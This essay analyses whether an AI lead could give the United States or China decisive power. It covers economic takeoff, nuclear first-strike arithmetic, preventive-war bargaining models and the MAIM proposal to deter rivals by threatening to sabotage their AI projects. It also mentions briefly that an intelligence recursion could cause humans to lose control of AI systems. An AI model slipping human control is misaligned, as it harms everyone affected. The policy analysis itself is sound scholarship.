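National AI adoption rates are a poor guide to power. Stanford's AI Index ranks the United States 24th in the world for civilian adoption, at 28 percent, while Singapore, a less powerful country, is at 61 percent.

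There are no comparable public figures for the two militaries. China doesn't publish a count of units that fight with AI, and American figures mostly cover contracts, users or purchases. In 2023 the Pentagon started a programme called Replicator to field thousands of autonomous drones within two years. It had delivered hundreds by the deadline, according to press reports at the time. Kahl says that American plans to stop an invasion of Taiwan increasingly depend on thousands or tens of thousands of such drones, so the shortfall may matter more than a gap of a few months between American and Chinese models.

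Economic hopes for an earlier revolutionary technology went largely unmet, which is another reason for caution. CNAS's *Promethean Rivalry* (2025) calls for the United States to extend its lead as far as possible, but concedes that the economic boost expected from nuclear energy proved marginal for both superpowers. Dan Wang, an analyst quoted by the Lowy Institute, doubts that superintelligence would give anyone a decisive advantage. He would rather see the United States build power plants, revive manufacturing and get firms to use AI, because China might do better once compute is no longer the main constraint.

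### The case that one country could outgrow the rest

All of this evidence comes from technologies that could not help with their own adoption. People had to redesign factories and train electricians, and American industry took about 40 years to get the full benefit of electricity. Advanced AI might do the equivalent work itself. It could clean an army's data, write the software that connects old systems, run millions of simulated tests and tutor every recruit. If skilled people are the scarce resource, as Ding argues, a country that can run millions of skilled AI workers has removed the main obstacle in his theory. It might also use them to design factories that need few people.

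Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to compress decades of technological progress into a few years. His example of the military effect is the 1991 Gulf War, when a coalition with weapons a few decades newer than Iraq's destroyed much of the Iraqi army and lost few soldiers. A country that far behind might lose even if it had better organisation or more factories.

Tom Davidson, a researcher at the institute Forethought, argues in *Could One Country Outgrow the Rest of the World?* (2025) that a country might gain overwhelming power without attacking anyone, because its economy grew so much faster than others. Today, adding machines raises output only until there are too few people to operate them. If AI and robots could do nearly all the work, a bigger economy could build more robots and chips, which would make it grow faster still.

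Suppose two economies are the same size and one automates seven months before the other. If each then doubles every 24 months, the leader's economy stays about 1.2 times as large as the other. If the first doubling takes 24 months but each later one takes a quarter less time than the one before, that ratio grows.

| Months after the leader starts | Leader's economy | Follower's economy | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
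| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 24 | 2 | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| 73 | 32 | 17 | 1.9 |
| 91 | 1,024 | 140 | 7.3 |

The leader stays seven months ahead throughout, but those seven months give it a far larger advantage by the end. Growth can't follow this path indefinitely, because it would become infinite in month 96. Shortages of land, energy or raw materials would slow the leader before then, while the follower was still speeding up. The outcome depends on how far the leader gets before it reaches those limits, and on whether it uses its advantage to hold the follower back.

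It is also unclear from this argument which country would pull away. The United States would start with many more AI workers because it has more compute, while China would have the advantage in factories, robots and electricity. If growth is limited mainly by cognitive work, the United States would grow faster, but if it is limited mainly by physical production, China could overtake it even with models that are seven months older. American growth would also depend on chips from Taiwan until the United States could make enough of its own.

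Some delays would remain even with very capable AI. Concrete has to set, missiles have to be tested in bad weather before anyone trusts them, and generals may refuse to hand decisions to systems they do not understand. Fear of defeat could shorten such delays, as it did in the Second World War, when the United States used an atomic bomb about three years after starting the Manhattan Project.

### Evidence that could settle the disagreement

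The most direct sign that AI is speeding up its own adoption would be a sharp fall in the time between a model's release and its routine use by combat units, such as from two years for models released in 2026 to three months for those released in 2028. A physical weapon would be a stronger test. If an American drone went from first sketch to thousands in trained units within a year, in peacetime, that would show that the 36-month timetable above is too slow.

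Armed forces could also compare models directly. They could give two similar brigades the same drones and sensors, supply one with the latest model and the other with a model seven months older, and have them fight repeated exercises. Then they could repeat the exercises with the older model assigned to a better-trained brigade. If the extra training made up for the older model, that would support Horowitz's theory, but if the brigade with the newer model still won, that would be evidence for Aschenbrenner's. The results would probably be secret, and exercises can't fully reproduce an enemy who adapts.

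The best test of Davidson's argument is how fast production of robots, chips and power equipment grows. A single jump in production would fit Ding's theory, since every general technology brings some gain. If production kept doubling, and each doubling took less time than the last, that would be much harder to explain without AI doing a large part of the work. By December 2026 hacking models had improved at something like this pace, but there was no public evidence that factories or armies were improving as fast.

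## Would a lead undo nuclear deterrence?

China could fall far behind in AI and still be safe from invasion, as long as some of its nuclear missiles would survive an American first attack. To escape retaliation, the United States would have to destroy the missiles before launch, cut the links that carry the order to fire, or intercept whatever China launched. It would probably need to do all three, and its leaders would have to be confident of success without having tried it.

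The present US lead of six or seven months almost certainly isn't enough for the United States to destroy China's nuclear forces in a first strike. A much larger lead could make such a strike more likely to succeed, but probably not likely enough for a president to order it. The more immediate risk is that China comes to doubt its own deterrent and responds in ways that make an accidental nuclear war more likely.

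### What China could retaliate with

China has about 620 nuclear warheads, according to *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026), which bases its estimate on satellite images, official documents and Pentagon reports. Beijing has never published a number. The breakdown below comes from the table *Chinese nuclear forces, 2026* (Kristensen and colleagues, 2026).

| Force | Launchers | Warheads |
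|---|---|---|
| Long-range missiles in silos | 343 | 221 |
| Long-range missiles on trucks | 132 | 188 |
| Missiles on six submarines | 72 | 72 |
| Regional missiles on trucks (DF-26) | 300 | 100 |
| Bombers | 20 | 20 |
| Warheads for launchers not yet in service | – | 19 |

The regional missiles can't reach the American mainland, but they can reach Japan and Guam, so an attacker that cared about its allies would have to destroy those missiles too.

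Nearly all of these warheads are stored away from their missiles. Kristensen and colleagues think perhaps 34 are on missiles at any time. The United States, Russia, Britain and France together keep about 2,100 on high alert, according to the Federation of American Scientists (2026). A surprise attack in peacetime would therefore face few Chinese missiles ready to fire. But a nuclear attack would more likely follow a period of rising tension, which would give China time to arm its missiles and move them. Many launchers shelter in tunnels across large mountain ranges, and Kristensen and colleagues think even a large nuclear power could not destroy them all.

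### What an attacker would have to do

A missile truck is easy to destroy but hard to find. If it drives at speed *v* for a time *t* after its last sighting, it could be anywhere in an area of

A = π(vt)².

An American land-based missile needs up to 30 minutes to reach China. By then, a truck carrying a Chinese missile at 60 kilometres an hour could be anywhere within an area of about 2,800 square kilometres. If a missile from a nearby submarine arrived in ten minutes, the area would shrink to about 310 square kilometres. Real trucks mostly keep to roads, so the actual areas are smaller. AI could shrink them further by searching satellite images faster than analysts can and updating the target while the missile is in flight. But China could enlarge them again without advanced technology by driving the trucks faster, since doubling a truck's speed quadruples the area. It could also hide trucks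 under nets or build decoys.

Submarines are harder to find because seawater blocks radar and the ocean is noisy. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, told 80,000 Hours that nuclear submarines are sometimes so quiet that they collide. An AI system might find them by combining faint signals from sonar, magnetic sensors and satellite images of wakes. China has only six missile submarines, and those in port are easy targets. But the United States would still have to follow every one at sea until it attacked, often in waters the Chinese navy protects. During parts of the Cold War, the United States tracked Soviet submarines well, because they were noisy and had to pass through narrow gaps, but never well enough for a disarming strike.

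Disabling China's nuclear command system would be hard, though it may look like the best use of AI because new models have improved fastest at hacking. States bury some command bunkers 700 metres deep and keep backup networks that use different software. An intruder would also need to stay hidden for a long time, and discovery could look like the start of a war. China could be more exposed than some states, since only its Central Military Commission can order a launch. But even a successful hack might only delay retaliation, because states can arrange it in advance. British submarines carry a letter that may contain orders to retaliate if a nuclear attack has destroyed the country, and the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to do something similar automatically.

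Any weapons that survived would have to get past missile defences. Warheads travel at about 20 times the speed of sound and may be accompanied by decoys that cost much less than interceptors. Winter-Levy says the United States is discussing a system that could cost $3.5 trillion over 20 years and might stop North Korea's long-range missiles, but not an arsenal as large as Russia's. AI could get better at telling warheads from decoys, but only with good data, and China could distort that data by staging misleading tests for American sensors to record.

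### The arithmetic of a nearly perfect attack

Suppose an attacker destroys each warhead before launch with probability *k*, and its defences stop each surviving warhead with probability *d*. If China has *N* warheads and each one's fate is independent of the others, the chance that at least one arrives is

1 − [1 − (1 − k)(1 − d)]^N.

If an attacker destroyed 99 percent of a rival's warheads before launch and intercepted 90 percent of the rest, each warhead would have only a one in 1,000 chance of getting through, but the risk that at least one gets through would still be high.

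| Chinese warheads | Chance that at least one arrives |
|---|---|
| 200 | 18% |
| 400 | 33% |
| 600 | 45% |
| 1,000 | 63% |

To reduce the risk to 1 percent against 600 warheads with the same defences, the attacker would have to destroy about 99.98 percent of them before launch, which no armed force has ever come close to doing.

The assumption that failures are independent is unrealistic. Missiles on the same submarine survive or sink together, and one hacked network could disable many launchers. The next table keeps 600 warheads and the same average success rates, but no longer treats all failures as independent.

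| How warheads survive | Chance that at least one arrives | Average number arriving if any do |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 45% | 1.3 |
| In groups of 12 | 30% | 2 |
| All destroyed in 98% of cases, half survive in the other 2% | 2% | 30 |

Failures with a shared cause help the attacker here, because they concentrate the surviving warheads in fewer cases. But in those cases many more warheads survive, and 30 could destroy most large American cities.

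Shared failures help the defender when the attacker hasn't allowed for them. Suppose American planners expect the outcome in the first row, but their figures leave out a one in 20 chance that a new Chinese decoy fools their targeting software everywhere and half the warheads survive. Including that chance raises the average number of warheads that arrive from 0.6 to about 2.

### Why the attacker could not be sure

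Someone would have to know that the success rate was 99 percent before acting on it. In his chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Fearon argues that even a far more intelligent system couldn't provide that knowledge.

He begins with the complexity of a disarming attack, which needs thousands of sensors, missiles, computers and people to work as planned at almost the same time. If the attack had 1,000 essential steps and each worked 99.99 percent of the time, all of them would work in only about 90 percent of attempts.

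The defender can also randomise its movements. A Chinese commander could choose a missile truck's route for the night by flipping a coin in a closed room. A better computer wouldn't help the attacker predict the result, because the attacker would have no information about the toss.

The United States would also lack suitable data for estimating the odds, because nobody has tried to disarm a large nuclear power. Simulations would depend on assumptions that might be wrong. The United States could test parts of a plan, for example by predicting where a Chinese truck will appear the next day and then checking. But it couldn't test whether crews would behave the same way in a crisis, or whether China had weapons that American sensors had never detected.

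Even a perfect missile shield might not undo nuclear deterrence, because a missile is only one way to deliver a bomb. Fearon suggests that a worried state could smuggle small nuclear devices into its enemy's territory or release underwater drones near the enemy's ports. Russia is already developing Poseidon, a very long-range nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently in part because of American missile defences. These alternatives are also dangerous, because a hidden bomb is hard to control.

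American wealth hasn't made North Korea safe to invade, so Fearon sees little reason to expect faster economic growth from AI to make China safe to invade. He compares war before nuclear weapons to wrestling, in which the stronger side usually wins. A crisis between nuclear powers is more like an auction in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. The side that cares more may bid higher, and an AI lead makes a country stronger without making it care more about Taiwan.

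In *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023), Edward Geist of RAND argues that finding all of a country's nuclear weapons may be beyond any computer. To find every launcher, a computer must work out which signals from different sensors belong to the same object. There are more than two quintillion ways to pair 20 sightings from one sensor with 20 from another. Good methods can solve that small problem without trying them all, but the problem becomes much harder with several sensors and many decoys. Geist's claim could be too strong, because approximate answers are often good enough, and Winter-Levy says he might not go that far. With an approximate answer, a president could locate most of the launchers but couldn't be sure that none were missing.

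Geist also expects AI to help the side that is hiding. He thinks it could work as a "fog of war machine", a phrase quoted in Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*. An AI system could plan the movements of hundreds of fake missile trucks so that they looked like real ones. China would not need the world's best model for this.

In forthcoming work, Coates applies a similar test to decisive strategic advantage. To gain such an advantage, a state would have to reduce the expected harm from retaliation to an acceptable level. According to Patell and Guest, Coates thinks the technical conditions for this are so demanding that even the only state with powerful AI would be unlikely to meet them.

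### The case that AI could make it possible

Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence could overcome these obstacles. In *Situational Awareness*, he imagines sensors that find the quietest submarines, and huge numbers of tiny drones that secretly locate and sabotage nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and colleagues likewise imagine a "transparent ocean", AI that locates every mobile launcher, and a missile defence that removes the enemy's ability to strike back. They call the result a "strategic monopoly". Both accounts list what superintelligence might invent without explaining how the inventions would work together, so they show that it could undo deterrence but not that it probably would.

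Govind Pimpale of the Foundation for American Innovation thinks nuclear forces have been safe so far because finding and intercepting them is too expensive, rather than physically impossible. He argues that by the mid-2030s, AI could make military hardware about ten times cheaper for the leading country, which could then afford large fleets of radar satellites, underwater drones that follow submarines, and tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit. More accurate missiles could use smaller warheads, which might reduce deaths from millions to tens of thousands and make the leading country more willing to attack. China could build more missiles, but if each one cost more than the interceptor that stopped it, China would lose the spending race.

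Pimpale's own figures suggest that a tenfold fall in costs would be harder to achieve than it sounds. At the two rocket companies he examines, research and administration account for roughly half to two-thirds of spending. If AI made all of that free, total costs would fall by a factor of two or three. A tenfold fall would also require much cheaper production and materials. Pimpale expects savings there too, since part of that cost is engineering work, but those savings are less certain.

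His missile defence example needs an even larger change, a hundredfold fall in the cost of an interceptor from $10 million to $100,000, against a $1 million missile. After a tenfold fall, the interceptor would cost as much as the missile, and China could still add cheap decoys.

Spending also can't remove all the uncertainty Fearon describes. More satellites would make truck-mounted missiles harder to hide, but they wouldn't let a state realistically test the whole attack. Fearon and Geist therefore have the better argument about whether an attacker could be certain of success.

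Pimpale and Aschenbrenner's argument about time is stronger. Nearly every defence described above depends on China noticing the threat and responding. If AI compressed many years of military research into one, China might not do so in time. Winter-Levy and Lalwani accept that very fast progress could open dangerous periods of vulnerability. China would see the United States building a new satellite fleet, but it might never notice better software for analysing the images that American satellites already collect. Even so, the US armed forces would have to build missiles, rehearse the attack and persuade the president to trust it.

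Another disagreement is about how much damage a government would accept. If an attack destroyed 90 percent of China's 620 warheads and American defences stopped none of the rest, 62 could still reach the United States. Many academics would see that as proof that deterrence had held. American policymakers have long put more value on limiting damage, because losing two cities is much less bad than losing 20. On that view, AI could make American threats more believable long before it made a perfect attack possible.

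The United States had a nuclear monopoly from 1945 to 1949 and did not use it to disarm the Soviet Union. A president considering a disarming strike on China today would face a harder choice, because China already has nuclear weapons and the expectation of success would rest on an AI system that had never carried out such an attack. I would be surprised if a president ordered one except in a war that already seemed likely to turn nuclear.

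### How China might respond to a weaker deterrent

A lead could change Chinese behaviour well before it made a disarming attack possible. John Shanahan, a retired American general, warns that AI that reliably located submarines could erode a state's confidence that it could retaliate (Shanahan, in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*).

China's simplest response is to build more warheads. The Pentagon expects it to have more than 1,000 by 2030, although it reported that production slowed in 2024. In the arithmetic above, going from 600 to 1,000 warheads raises the chance that at least one arrives from 45 to 63 percent. If the United States then improved its interception rate from 90 to 95 percent, the chance would fall to 39 percent, and China would have a reason to build again. China probably has enough nuclear material for about 1,000 warheads, but would need to produce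 more material to go far beyond that.

China's nuclear build-up was already under way when Chinese and American AI models became a major strategic concern, so it is not evidence that China fears American AI. The China specialist Tong Zhao attributes it largely to a belief that apparent weakness invited American assertiveness, according to Semafor. Forecasts of the size of China's arsenal have been poor. *The 2025 Pentagon Assessment of Chinese Nuclear Weapons Capabilities* (Schneider, 2026) quotes an American commander who said that China had outpaced every previous estimate. But in 1984 American intelligence predicted more than 800 Chinese warheads by 1994, and in 2020 the Pentagon counted only a little over 200.

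China could also spread its weapons out and let local commanders fire them if they lost contact with Beijing. That would make a disarming attack harder, but it would also enable more people to start a nuclear war. Faster missile trucks would also have more accidents.

The most dangerous response may be *launch on warning*, which means firing missiles when sensors detect an attack but before the enemy's warheads land. The attacker's ability to destroy silos would not matter if the missiles had already left them. If China launched 150 silo-based warheads in time and American defences stopped 90 percent, about 15 would arrive. But Chinese leaders would have only minutes to decide whether the warning was real. In 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported American missile launches after detecting sunlight reflected from clouds, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false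 alarm.

The Pentagon believes China is moving towards this policy, which the Chinese military calls "early warning counterstrike". China had about five early-warning satellites by early 2025, and its missile forces have practised launching under attack. In a 2021 exercise, a commander who learned that an enemy missile would hit in five minutes ordered his unit to fire from where it stood. Kristensen and colleagues warn that it is unclear from the report of the exercise whether the unit was nuclear, and that faster launches don't prove a change of policy. They also point out that a larger force could make Chinese leaders less worried about a surprise attack and less likely to overreact. A larger force might therefore be safer than a smaller one that is prepared to launch more quickly.

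### Real and feared vulnerability

China's leaders could believe their weapons were vulnerable even if they were safe, a possibility Mueller stresses in the collection by Kreps and colleagues. Suppose American software could find only 30 percent of China's missile trucks, but Chinese intelligence thought it could find 95 percent. China would have nearly as much reason to build more weapons or launch on warning as if the software really could find 95 percent. In an extreme case, fear might lead China to attack the AI project.

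Washington could not easily correct the mistake. To prove that its software was weak, it would have to reveal how the software worked, and even then Beijing might suspect that a better version was running elsewhere. Boasts about AI dominance would make the problem worse.

China might also make the opposite error, trusting a nuclear force that American software could track and so failing to fix the weakness. The situation would look calm until a crisis, when American leaders might be tempted to use an advantage that Beijing didn't know they had.

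### What deterrence does not cover

Nuclear weapons are good at deterring threats to a state's survival, but much less useful against smaller ones. If American hackers stole files from a Chinese ministry, China couldn't credibly threaten to destroy Los Angeles in response. Hendrycks and colleagues use "subnuclear dominance" to mean the ability to subdue rivals without upsetting the nuclear balance, for example with a sudden cyberattack on critical infrastructure or much better drones. A state that led in AI could also win more trade, spread propaganda, or help a partner take a disputed island.

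"Dominance" probably overstates what such methods can achieve. The American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, yet sanctions and other pressure have not made Moscow give way on matters it considers vital. Winter-Levy says sanctions, cyberattacks and information campaigns have an extremely mixed record of coercing nuclear powers. AI might improve these tools, but a threat large enough to force China to give way on Taiwan could also bring back the nuclear risk.

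Nobody knows exactly what kind of attack would lead China to use nuclear weapons. China promises never to use them first, but Chinese officials have said privately that it might do so in response to a conventional attack on its nuclear forces. The Pentagon thinks China might also use them after any non-nuclear attack with effects comparable to those of a nuclear one. A cyberattack that cut power to several provinces for weeks could come close to having such effects.

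The threshold would be especially unclear in a war over Taiwan. China's DF-26 missile can carry either a conventional or a nuclear warhead, and probably about a third of its launchers have a nuclear role. An American commander might use AI to find and strike the launchers because their conventional missiles threatened aircraft carriers and the base on Guam. The better the AI was at finding them, the more of China's nuclear force the strikes would destroy, and Beijing would have to guess whether the United States intended that.

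## When the side that is behind might attack or sabotage

A government that expects its country to be much weaker in a few years may decide to fight while it still has a fair chance of winning. Political scientists call this a *preventive attack*. If Beijing believed that an American AI project would leave China defenceless, it might hack or bomb the project before it succeeded. Washington could be tempted to do the same if a Chinese project were about to pull ahead.

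Nuclear weapons make an open attack on either country's territory very unlikely, though a government that feared for its survival might take the risk. Covert sabotage is much more likely, because it takes fewer resources and the attacker can deny it.

### Why states can usually avoid war

Fearon, who doubts that AI could undo nuclear deterrence, is best known for his work on why two sides fight a costly war instead of agreeing in advance on roughly the outcome that fighting would produce. He gave his answer in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995).

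Suppose two states, D and R, both want something worth 1 to each of them, such as influence over East Asia. In a war, D would win all of it with probability p. The war would cost D an amount cD and R an amount cR, so it is worth p − cD to D and 1 − p − cR to R. If a peaceful deal gives D a share x, both sides prefer the deal to war when

p − cD < x < p + cR.

If p is 0.5, cD is 0.2 and cR is 0.1, any deal that gives D between 30 and 60 percent is better for both sides than fighting. The width of this range is the sum of the two costs, so a more destructive war leaves more room for a deal.

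States can still fail to agree on a settlement. If D believes it would win 90 percent of the time, it will refuse anything below 70 percent of what is in dispute, while R, which thinks the odds are even, will offer no more than 60. R can't rely on what D says about its own strength, because D gains by exaggerating. AI could make such disagreements more common, since both countries have unreleased models and neither has used its best ones in a major war.

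### When one side is getting weaker

Even two states that agree about their relative strength may fight if it is about to change. In *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), Robert Powell argues that large, rapid shifts in power lie behind many wars that seem to have different causes. The rising state might sincerely promise to treat the declining state well after it has become stronger, but no court can enforce the promise, and the rising state will be able to demand new terms.

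Suppose D's chance of winning a war will fall from p1 now to p2 later, and D gives the future a weight d between 0 and 1. The best D can hope for if it waits is to get everything today, and later to get the largest share that R would rather concede than fight over. D attacks if war is better even than that:

p1 − cD > (1 − d) + d(p2 + cR).

If d = 0.9, p1 = 0.5, p2 = 0.1, cD = 0.2 and cR = 0.1, attacking is worth 0.30 to D and waiting is worth 0.28, so D attacks. R can't prevent this by offering more today, because the 0.28 already includes D getting everything today.

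D waits if its cost of war rises to 0.3, because attacking is then worth 0.20. It also waits if it thinks the shift has only a 50% chance of happening, because its expected chance of winning a later war is then 0.3 and waiting is worth 0.46.

Both results depend on R being generous later. R might instead concede only enough to keep D from fighting, which is p2 − cD, or nothing if that is below zero.

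| Case | Attacking now | Waiting, if R is generous later | Waiting, if R concedes the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting figures | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.10 |
| War costs D 0.3 | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.10 |
| The shift is only half likely | 0.30 | 0.46 | 0.24 |

If D expects the minimum, it attacks in all three cases. A state that expects harsh treatment may therefore fight even when the war would be destructive or the shift in power might never happen, which is why believable reassurance is so valuable.

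A slow decline is less dangerous than a sudden one, because the rising state can compensate the declining one a little at each stage. An American lead that grew from seven months to nine would leave plenty of time for such bargaining. There might be much less time if automated AI research extended the lead from months to years within a year.

For nuclear powers, the cost of war matters most. In this example, an attack is worth less than zero if the cost is above 0.5, so D would rather lose the whole dispute than fight. Nuclear war would cost far more than that in almost any dispute. The exception would be a government that expected losing the AI race to end its rule or its country's independence, which it might consider nearly as bad as nuclear war.

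### Sabotage as a cheaper choice

D could also sabotage whatever is making R stronger. Suppose it can hack R's AI project at a cost of 0.02, with a 30 percent chance of preventing the shift in power. If the shift never happens and R is generous, waiting is worth 0.64 rather than 0.28. Sabotage is then worth

0.3 × 0.64 + 0.7 × 0.28 − 0.02 ≈ 0.37,

which is more than D gets from either war or waiting.

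Now suppose the sabotage might start a nuclear war, which D values at −1, as far below losing everything as winning everything is above it. An open attack is still worth 0.30 to D, so sabotage is worth trying only if the risk of such a war is below about 5 percent. D might think that planting a hidden flaw in the project's software carried less risk than that, but it could hardly think so of a missile attack.

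### The temptation to defend a monopoly

A state that is ahead can also expect to lose relative power, because its rival may catch up. Suppose the only country with AGI would have a 0.8 probability of winning a war now, but only 0.5 once its rival had AGI too. If war would reduce each side's payoff by 0.1, attacking is worth 0.70 and waiting at most 0.64. The leader would be fighting a weaker opponent, whereas a state trying to stop its rival from getting AGI may have to fight a stronger one.

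This may help to explain the main finding of *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025). The paper identifies variables that raise or lower the risk of preventive war and applies them to three scenarios for a race to AGI. It concludes that war is unlikely, but more likely as an attempt to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. The abstract of a later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, reports the same pattern for preventive attacks. If the United States got AGI first, a Chinese attack might therefore be less likely than an American attack to stop China from getting it too.

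The conclusion depends on what leaders believe about AGI, which Import AI says creates a dilemma for people who advise governments. Explaining how powerful AI might become helps leaders prepare for it, but it also gives those who believe the explanation more reason to attack. Keeping leaders ignorant is hardly safer, because they might then discover the problem in the middle of a crisis.

In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Kreps and Brundage disagree about whether a faster race would reduce the danger. Kreps thinks the main risk comes from a long period in which neither side knows how close the other is to AGI, so faster and more open progress could be safer. Brundage thinks speed is dangerous in itself. The bargaining model supports Kreps on openness, because states that know each other's strength are less likely to misjudge a deal. But it gives little support for going faster, since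 a faster shift leaves less time to compensate the state that is falling behind.

### Earlier attempts to stop a rival's programme

In 1963 and 1964 the United States considered attacking China's nuclear programme before China had a bomb. President Kennedy asked Averell Harriman, his envoy in Moscow, to find out whether the Soviet Union would help stop the programme or at least accept American action. Khrushchev showed no interest. A State Department study in April 1964 argued that a Chinese bomb would not change the military balance enough to justify the risks of an attack. In September President Johnson's senior advisers decided against an unprovoked American strike, and China tested its first bomb a month later.

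In the model's terms, the Americans expected their own strength to fall only slightly. They also understood China's nuclear programme less well than they thought. Their analysts expected its first bomb to use plutonium, but it used enriched uranium, so they had misjudged which part of the programme was furthest along.

Israel did attack in June 1981, when its aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-supplied reactor near Baghdad that had not yet started operating. Iraq was already at war with Iran and could do little to retaliate. But Saddam Hussein then put far more money and people into a secret programme to enrich uranium, and inspectors learned how large it was only after the 1991 Gulf War. Historians disagree about whether the attack delayed an Iraqi bomb or brought one closer.

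Stuxnet, a computer worm discovered in 2010, is the closest precedent for covert sabotage of an AI project. Most experts attribute it to the United States and Israel. It changed the speed of centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant while showing the operators normal readings, and it probably destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges. Iran replaced them, and estimates of the delay to its nuclear programme range from a few months to about two years.

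Israel and the probable creators of Stuxnet chose targets in countries that could not retaliate with nuclear weapons, so these cases are poor evidence that anyone would bomb a data centre in China or the United States. Stuxnet is more informative about hacking, because the attackers did real damage without starting a war.

A delay would also matter more in AI. Losing a year mattered only moderately to a nuclear programme that would take a decade, but a year is longer than the best American AI developers' current lead. China could therefore gain from sabotage without permanently stopping an American project, since it might need only enough time to catch up.

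### How MAIM is supposed to work

Hendrycks and colleagues think that states could use the threat of sabotage to keep the peace. Under what they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), each side threatens to disable any project the other uses to seek AI dominance. A government that expects a rival to disable its project has less reason to begin. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that the leading AI powers are already in this position because AI projects are so easy to sabotage.

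The name MAIM imitates mutual assured destruction, in which a state threatens to retaliate after a nuclear attack. Under MAIM, a state threatens to act before its rival's AI project succeeds. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, compare this to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. They say it can therefore work even if the victim never learns who was responsible. They hope only that MAIM will hold back the most dangerous projects for some years, until the rivals can agree on a system with reliable inspections.

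They most want to deter what they call an *intelligence recursion*, in which AI systems develop better AI systems without human researchers. They think this is the most likely way for a small lead to become overwhelming. It could also cause humans to lose control of the AI systems, which would threaten America's allies as much as its rivals.

A state would try milder forms of attack before using missiles. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney lists six kinds of attack that China might make on an American project, from mildest to most severe, and thinks they become much less likely as they become more severe.

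| Attack | Main problem for the attacker |
|---|---|
| Hacking training runs and data centres | The developer may restore its systems quickly |
| Unattributed physical sabotage, such as cutting fibre-optic cables | Repairs may take only days, and agents may be caught |
| Repeated assassinations of leading researchers | The knowledge is spread among many people, and the victim's public would be outraged |
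| Conventional missile strikes on data centres and the power grid | The United States would treat it as an act of war |
| Small nuclear strikes on AI infrastructure | Nuclear retaliation |
| Nuclear explosions high above the country, to destroy electronics | The same, with damage to hospitals, water supplies and much else |

A gradual approach would let the attacker show how serious it was and leave time to negotiate. Suppose China corrupted one training run and told Washington privately that it would do worse if the work continued. American officials would learn that China was willing to act, which they could not have learned from a speech in Beijing. But they might also conclude that they were under attack and should speed up.

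### Seeing the rival's progress

To sabotage an American project in time, China would have to know that the project was becoming dangerous. Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that states would often misjudge this. Spies and satellites can count chips and data centres, but a better algorithm may matter just as much and would not show up in those counts. DeepSeek's R1 model surprised many American officials in January 2025 because its developers had used far less computing power than the officials expected.

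Arnold also expects progress to come in bursts and to be spread across many laboratories, at least a dozen of them in the United States. He adds that the spying itself could raise tensions, because the Americans would have no way to tell whether a Chinese agent inside one of their laboratories was there to check for a dangerous project or to steal its methods. Both governments would also have reason to spread false information about their progress.

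A rough calculation shows how serious false alarms could be. Suppose there is a 2 percent chance in a given year that the rival is about to break away. Suppose also that intelligence agencies would detect a real breakaway 90 percent of the time, but would raise a false alarm in 10 percent of the years without one. The chance that an alarm is real is

(0.02 × 0.9) / (0.02 × 0.9 + 0.98 × 0.1) ≈ 16 percent.

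Even fairly good intelligence would be wrong about five times out of six, because real breakaways are rare.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. They are right, but the objection still counts against MAIM in particular, because a policy that relies on attacking in time needs good intelligence more than a policy of defence does. They answer the objection better by proposing inspections and devices that verify where chips are. These measures could help a great deal if both governments accepted them, though governments that trusted each other that much would have less need for threats.

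### Where to draw the line

AI development has no event as unmistakable as an incoming nuclear missile was during the Cold War. Delaney points out that the United States could add computing power and enlarge its training runs a little at a time, so that no single step seemed worth a war.

Even a recursion, which Hendrycks and Khoja offer as a clear red line, is likely to arrive gradually. In August, Claude led 26 percent of Anthropic's AI research and development, which was not a recursion in their sense because people still supervised the work. It is unclear whether 60 percent would qualify, or 95 percent with a manager who approves everything. A Chinese agency would also have to find out the figure, which depends on how the company chooses to measure it.

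Hendrycks and Khoja reply that vague threats can still deter. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They have never said exactly how destructive it would have to be, and no rival has tested the threat by taking down the power grid. Delaney gives the example of Russian aircraft near NATO territory. Nobody has published a rule for when NATO would shoot one down, but Russia would probably be bolder if it knew that NATO never would.

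In these examples, a government knows what it is doing. A pilot who crosses a border has done something definite, even if the response is uncertain. But an AI company that lets its models do a little more of its research each month might cross a Chinese red line without anyone in Washington noticing. Ambiguous red lines therefore work less well for AI than in these examples, though regular talks between the two governments could reduce the problem.

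China may also have too little time to respond. David Abecassis, another critic, thinks a recursion could produce superintelligence in days or weeks. If he is right, China would have to act against earlier and more ordinary research, which would produce many more false alarms. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections give it months to years, which would let China act after the recursion began.

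### Reaching the targets

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that the large, hot data centres used for frontier training are hard to hide or put underground, and that most laboratories have weak defences against state hackers. Protecting everything would take years and use money developers want to spend on research.

In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, the RAND researchers Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) are more sceptical that MAIM would make the rivalry safer. Mazarr repeated their main objections in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. He argues that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. The argument is especially strong for China, because the missiles it would need to reach a data centre in Virginia normally carry nuclear warheads. American officers who saw one coming could not safely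 assume it carried ordinary explosives.

China might cause a serious delay by attacking only a few sites, because the largest training runs depend on a limited number of them. Losing those sites could disrupt the most advanced work for months. But the researchers and copies of their models would survive, and the work could move to whatever computers remained. American companies have so much compute that they could probably replace a damaged site more easily than Chinese companies could. Sabotage would therefore hurt a Chinese project more than a comparable American one, which is a problem for a theory in which both sides hold each other back.

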